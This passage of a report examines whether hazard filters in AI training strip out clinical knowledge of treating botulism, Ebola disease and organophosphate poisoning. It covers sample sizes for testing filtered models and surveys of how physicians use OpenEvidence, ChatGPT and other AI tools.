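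Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. For two systems with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of cases each one needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell 85% from 75%, that is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250 cases for each system.

D takes more because it combines four uncertain numbers instead of two. With accuracy near 80%, each of them contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the sum. Detecting a D of 10 points therefore takes 7.85 × 0.64 / 0.01, or about 500 answers in each of the four cells. Larger effects are easier to find:

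| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Tell 85% accuracy from 75% | About 250 for each system |
| Detect the D of −14 points in the example | About 290 in each of four cells |
| Detect a D of 10 points, with accuracy near 80% | About 500 in each of four cells |
| Tell a 3.1% rate of high-harm records from 0.8% | About 550 for each group |

The last row uses the rates from Taihe Hospital, where each group had 256 records, less than half of what the comparison needed.

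With only 100 cases in each cell, the example's D of −14 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 3. With 500 cases per cell, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, which is small enough to show a loss.

These numbers hold only if every answer is independent, which is hard to achieve because the number of distinct cases one can write about botulism is limited. Suppose a researcher writes 50 cases and rewords each one ten times. If the results for different wordings of a case have a correlation of 0.6, the 500 answers provide only about as much information as 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 78 separate cases. Repeated runs of the same wording add even less. Covering more agents and more kinds of patient is better than rewording or rerunning the same cases.

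Giving both models the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, because a case that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, about 250 hazard cases and 250 ordinary ones would be enough to detect a D of 10 points.

The full version, with 500 of each, would produce 2,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, one clinician would need about 167 hours to grade them, so most researchers would have another model do the bulk of the grading and ask clinicians to check a sample.

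A hospital can reject a bad product with a smaller study than this. If a system omits the antitoxin in four of the first five botulism cases, the hospital can stop testing. Approving a product takes more evidence, because a system that makes no dangerous errors in 60 cases could still have a true rate of dangerous errors as high as 5%.

### A first run on public models

Anyone with a suitable computer could now run a first version of this test on the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, which are a proper pair for calculating D.

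The cases would need some changes because these models have had no chat training and are poor at holding a conversation about a patient. The researcher could give each model the same brief chat training, without any text about the agents being tested, or replace the cases with short factual questions. Multiple-choice questions need particular care because an option's length can give away the answer. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option gets 46% right, nearly twice the score from guessing. Having the model rate each answer separately avoids some of this problem, and the researcher should also keep the options about the same length.

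Botulism and Ebola disease are the main subjects to test, since the filter targeted biology. Organophosphate poisoning is a useful check because the filter wasn't aimed at it. D should be close to zero for questions about treating it with atropine. If D is large, either the filter removed much more than its makers intended or the test is flawed.

A clearly negative D for botulism would be good evidence that a hazard filter can remove response knowledge. A result near zero would be harder to interpret, because the models have only 6.9 billion parameters and even the unfiltered one may never have learned which virus the Ebola antibodies are for. The researcher should check this before comparing it with the filtered models. Each version of the filter also has only one released model, so a difference of a few points could come from ordinary variation between training runs.

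Even a clear result would not show how much knowledge a model of the size that hospitals use would lose through filtering. A large model has more knowledge to lose, but it may also learn a fact from the few documents that the filter misses. Measuring the loss would take a large model trained on filtered data and an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, and probably only a developer could afford to train both.

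## Whether clinicians use these systems, and for such cases

Even a medical AI system that passes every test can fill the gaps left by hazard filters only if clinicians consult it when a patient has a rare poisoning or infection, such as botulism. Most physicians now use AI at work, but many use it for paperwork, and those who ask it about patients may well use a general chatbot.

### What the surveys count

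The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 and found that 72% used at least one AI application, nearly double the 38% in 2023. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% use AI in their practices, and this is the most widely quoted figure. But the 81% includes the 9% who weren't sure which applications their practice offered, and the survey report, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, describes it as "any awareness or use".

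Far fewer doctors ask AI about medicine. In the AMA survey, 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Most of the other common uses were paperwork, such as discharge instructions, billing codes and replies to patients' messages. The 81% would include any doctor who uses AI only for billing and may never ask it about an antitoxin.

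Doximity, a professional network for US doctors that offers its own AI assistant, surveyed its members in March and April 2025 and again between November 2025 and January 2026. The share using AI in their practice rose from 47% in the first round to 63% in the second, and was 54% across all 3,151 respondents in both rounds. Literature search was the most common use, at 35% in the second round. The survey covered 15 specialties but not emergency medicine or infectious diseases, so it left out many of the doctors most likely to see a poisoning or a case of Ebola first.

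In Doximity's second round, 63% of the physicians surveyed used AI, and 74% of those users did so at least daily. Daily users were therefore about 47% of all respondents (0.63 × 0.74). *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, an article from the market research company EMARKETER, overstates daily use by giving the 74% as a share of all physicians.

A March 2026 survey is more useful because it asked 1,165 physicians in the US, the UK, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy which tools they use. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes*, 83% used ChatGPT, 50% Gemini, 36% OpenEvidence and 32% UpToDate's AI search. Some caution is warranted because EMARKETER wrote the article for drug marketers and doesn't name the survey's sponsor.

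Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, found almost the opposite at one hospital in Atlanta. In August and September 2025 they surveyed the 70 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after its inpatients. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work. OpenEvidence was the main tool for 28 of those 36, and ChatGPT for 4.

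| Survey | Who answered | Use AI at work | Closest figure for clinical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, early 2026 | US physicians | 72% | 39% summarise research and standards of care |
| Doximity, second round | US physicians in 15 specialties | 63% | 35% search the literature |
| International survey, March 2026 | Physicians in seven countries | 92% | 73% say AI influences their clinical decisions |
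| Bagla and colleagues, 2025 | 54 clinicians at one US hospital | 67% | 59% ask miscellaneous clinical questions |

The Atlanta and international results conflict less than they seem to. Bagla and colleagues asked only which tool each person used most, so a doctor who mainly used OpenEvidence and sometimes ChatGPT counted only as an OpenEvidence user. The international survey counted every tool and included countries where OpenEvidence is hard to get. Its 83% may also include ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's medical version of ChatGPT.

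The international figures also show that many doctors use both kinds of tool. If 83% use ChatGPT and 36% use OpenEvidence, at least 19% must use both (83 + 36 − 100), which is more than half of the OpenEvidence users.

### How widely doctors use OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is the medical product with the most published data on use, although much of it comes from the company. In March 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reported the company's estimate that 40% of US doctors used the product daily. By July, a press release from OpenEvidence (2026) said that a majority of US physicians used it daily, on average. Paragi notes that nobody has published how the company defines or samples daily use.

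These claims can be checked against a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Patel, Finlayson and colleagues analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 556,200 of these clinicians were physicians, and that the number of monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses articles to the company. These authors and the publisher have an interest in the product's success, but no obvious reason to undercount its users.

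The study supports the company's figures for volume. *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), from the Austrian medical news site Gesund.at, gives an average of nearly 40 questions per active user in June 2026, or about 28 million in total. This fits well with Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which reports nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April.

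The claims about daily use don't fit the study's figures. Physicians made up 58% of the study's users. If they made up the same share in June, about 410,000 physicians used OpenEvidence at least once that month. The US has roughly a million physicians, so for most of them to use it daily, more than 500,000 would have to use it on an ordinary day. Unless the study missed a great many physicians, a reasonable estimate is that 40% use the service in a month, and daily use must be well below that.

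Even so, OpenEvidence was the most used medical product in both the Atlanta and the international survey, although UpToDate's AI search was only four points behind in the international one. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence asks it about 37 questions a month. Doctors adopted it largely without their hospitals' help, because it is free to US professionals and funded by drug and device advertising. At the Atlanta hospital, two thirds of respondents used AI although the hospital hadn't endorsed or installed any of these tools.

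This weakens the checks a hospital can write into a purchase contract. A hospital may trace the base model of the assistant it bought, test the assistant on poisonings and negotiate notice of every change, while its doctors use a different one on their phones. In Doximity's survey, only 8% of physicians said that their institution's process for making decisions about AI was clear and that they understood its policies. A hospital should find out which products its staff use before it tests any product on botulism.

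### When doctors can choose any tool

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, observed which tools doctors used when they could choose for themselves. They gave six written cases to each of 101 US physicians, all in general fields and 21 of them in emergency medicine. For two cases, the doctors could use search engines and reference works but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything they liked.

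When the doctors could choose their own tools, they used a wide range, from standard reference works to medical AI products, and only some of these were associated with better treatment plans. In the 202 responses in this part of the study, doctors used OpenEvidence in 22.3% (about 45) and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other outside chatbots combined in 19.8% (about 40), which suggests that they use both kinds of tool about equally. OpenEvidence announced the result as a victory, but a difference of five responses is much too small to show a preference.

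Only 72 of the 101 physicians appear to have sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and those who did averaged fewer than two per case. Access to the AI improved the physicians' plans overall, but Wu and colleagues found many appropriate recommendations in the conversations that physicians had left out of their final plans. A doctor could therefore fail to order botulinum antitoxin even after an assistant mentioned it.

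The study also measured how much harm the systems' advice could do if a doctor followed it exactly. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while giving no advice would have done so in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, the same type of failure as leaving the antitoxin out of an answer about botulism.

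The four medical products in *NOHARM*, which all use retrieval, had the lowest rates of severe error. This supports the view that doctors should prefer them to general chatbots, but the products did worse when the researchers typed cases in by hand, as a doctor would, than through the automated connection used for the main test, though the two tests took place on different dates. EMARKETER also describes work by a team at NYU Langone that found general models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The cases in *NOHARM* came from questions that outpatient doctors had sent to specialists, which were rarely urgent, so they are weak evidence about poisonings.

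### What this means for filtering general models

The surveys don't support a clear division between a public that uses general models and doctors who use medical ones, which a developer might cite to defend a hazard filter. If most physicians use ChatGPT, removing knowledge of how to respond to toxins and pathogens from its underlying model can affect patient care even when no medical company is involved. Safety classifiers can have the same effect, because a doctor who asks a public chatbot about nerve-agent treatment gets the same settings as everyone else.

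The surveys don't show how often this happens. Some of the 83% may use ChatGPT mainly for letters, and a chatbot that can search the web may find CDC's page on botulism even if its model never learned the content. But a developer can't assume that clinicians use only medical systems. It would be sensible to test a filtered general model on response knowledge before releasing it, as a hospital would test a medical product.

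Doctors' trust in the answers also matters. In the international survey, 80% were satisfied with AI's answers to their medical questions. A doctor who has had a year of good answers about blood pressure from a chatbot has little reason to suspect that it is unusually weak on toxins.

### Clinicians without access to a medical product

OpenEvidence verifies its US users by their National Provider Identifier, which the federal government issues to healthcare providers. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have no difficulty with this, and they averaged 44.5 questions in each month they used the service, compared with 37.1 for physicians. Ward nurses and paramedics are less likely to have a number, since it exists mainly for billing and they rarely bill for their own work. Bagla and colleagues note that people without an account can ask a limited number of questions. That may be enough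 in a single emergency but won't lead to regular use.

This gap is significant because nurses and paramedics often meet the patient first. The triage nurse may be the one who asks about travel to an area with Ebola, and a paramedic has to put on protective equipment before touching a farm worker covered in pesticide. If they don't recognize the danger, even a very good assistant that only the doctor uses will come too late to protect them.

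In a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, which owns UpToDate, 44% of nurses used generative AI daily and 18% never did, compared with 52% and 9% of doctors (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*). These figures cover all generative AI, so they don't show how many nurses had a medical product. The AMA, Doximity and international surveys covered only physicians, not nurses or paramedics.

Access also depends on the country. According to Gesund.at, OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU in spring 2026, and doctors in Germany and Austria can no longer use it. A German emergency doctor who wants a quick answer from AI now has one fewer alternative to a general chatbot. The company still counted 1.2 million users outside the US that spring.

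The mismatch is worse in the places where these illnesses are most common. Most deaths from pesticide self-poisoning occur in poorer farming regions, and the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Clinicians there see far more of these patients than American doctors do, and are less likely to have a Micromedex subscription or a supplier willing to negotiate a contract. Many would have to use a free general chatbot, or an open-weight model where the internet is unreliable. If developers filter those models, the loss of response knowledge would most affect the places that need it most often.

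### Questions about poisonings and rare infections

Clinicians almost certainly ask medical AI about poisons sometimes. If only one OpenEvidence question in a thousand concerned a poisoning, that would be about 28,000 questions in June 2026. One of the examples that Bagla and colleagues collected was a question about the causes of false-positive urine drug screens. This is a toxicology question, but it isn't urgent, so it is weak evidence of what the same doctor would do with a patient who is struggling to breathe.

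Small collections of real questions can't show whether clinicians use these systems for such cases. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng et al., 2026) used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence. If one question in a thousand concerned a poisoning, a random sample of that size would probably contain none. The *JAMA* data are large enough, because Patel and colleagues had a language model sort 38.8 million questions by purpose and topic. The company or its academic partners could therefore count those about botulism, Ebola disease and organophosphates, and check how many came from emergency departments.

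In their broader results, emergency physicians had the highest share of questions outside their own specialty, at 88%. This is partly a matter of definition, because they treat every kind of illness and a question about heart failure presumably counts as cardiology. Still, it shows that they use the tool for unfamiliar subjects, and a rare toxin would be a very unfamiliar one.

The second pattern is less encouraging, because only 14% of physicians' questions concerned diagnosis, while about 33% concerned treatment and management. If a doctor mistakes botulism for Guillain-Barré syndrome and asks only how to treat that, even a good answer may not mention botulism. Paragi describes a study at Cambridge Health Alliance in which reviewers rated OpenEvidence's answers to trainee doctors at 3.75 out of 4 for relevance but only 1.95 for changing the clinical decision. The answers mostly confirmed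 what the doctors already thought. That works well for common illnesses, but a doctor who has missed botulism needs a tool that suggests a different diagnosis.

### A familiar tool or a telephone call

Some people expect doctors to use their everyday AI tool in an emergency because it is already open and familiar. Others expect them to phone an expert, such as a poison centre or the health department. Each is probably right about a different part of the case.

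A doctor who does not yet suspect poisoning has no reason to call a poison centre. The AI tool may be the only source the doctor consults, since the doctor can enter a list of symptoms without knowing what links them. The case for using the familiar tool, and for making sure that its model can recognise rare toxins, is strongest at this stage.

Once the doctor suspects the right illness, the importance of the call depends on the illness:

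- **Botulism:** the doctor can't get the antitoxin without calling the health department, so AI can't replace the call.
- **Ebola disease:** the clinic has to report the case and arrange a test, and the health department will take over much of the advice.
- **Organophosphate poisoning:** the hospital probably has atropine in stock, so a doctor could treat the patient from start to finish without speaking to a toxicologist.

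AI is therefore most likely to replace expert advice in cases of pesticide poisoning. Its mistakes would also be hardest to catch there, because no one else would necessarily hear about the case.

Clinicians may also use AI less in emergencies than the usage figures suggest, since even those who use it daily on the ward may not stop to type while a patient is having a seizure. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in the emergency department of a large hospital, reported that the system was safe to introduce but that staff used it steadily less over four weeks, perhaps because they found it slow or learned which questions weren't worth asking. In Atlanta, most respondents who used AI rarely used it for tasks such as listing possible diagnoses.

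These surveys contain little evidence that doctors avoid AI because they would rather talk to someone. Of the 18 people in Atlanta who didn't use it, 14 preferred other resources such as PubMed and only 2 preferred to consult a colleague. But they were describing ordinary work, in which a doctor has time to read, and few would have had a poisoned patient in mind.

Long-term reliance on AI could make its gaps more dangerous. Nonalgorithmic describes a brain-scanning study in which 36 young adults looked at pictures and then learned whether they would have to remember them. When they expected a reminder at the test, their brain activity mostly resembled that of people told to forget. Remembering pictures for a few moments is different from learning medicine over several years, so the study doesn't show that doctors are losing knowledge. But if doctors stop memorising rare antidotes because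 they expect AI to supply them, and a filter has removed the same facts from the model, they will have nothing to check its answer against.

It would be fairly easy to find out whether doctors use AI systems for these cases. US poison centres already record calls from hospitals and the substances involved, so a researcher could check whether calls about pesticides fall as AI use rises, after allowing for changes in the number of poisonings. The staff who take the calls could also ask whether the doctor consulted an AI system first, which one, and what it advised. For botulism the record could be nearly complete, because public health officials could ask the same questions of every doctor who calls for the antitoxin. They would also learn how long the doctor took to call, which matters more to the patient than whether the doctor got the idea from an AI system or a textbook.
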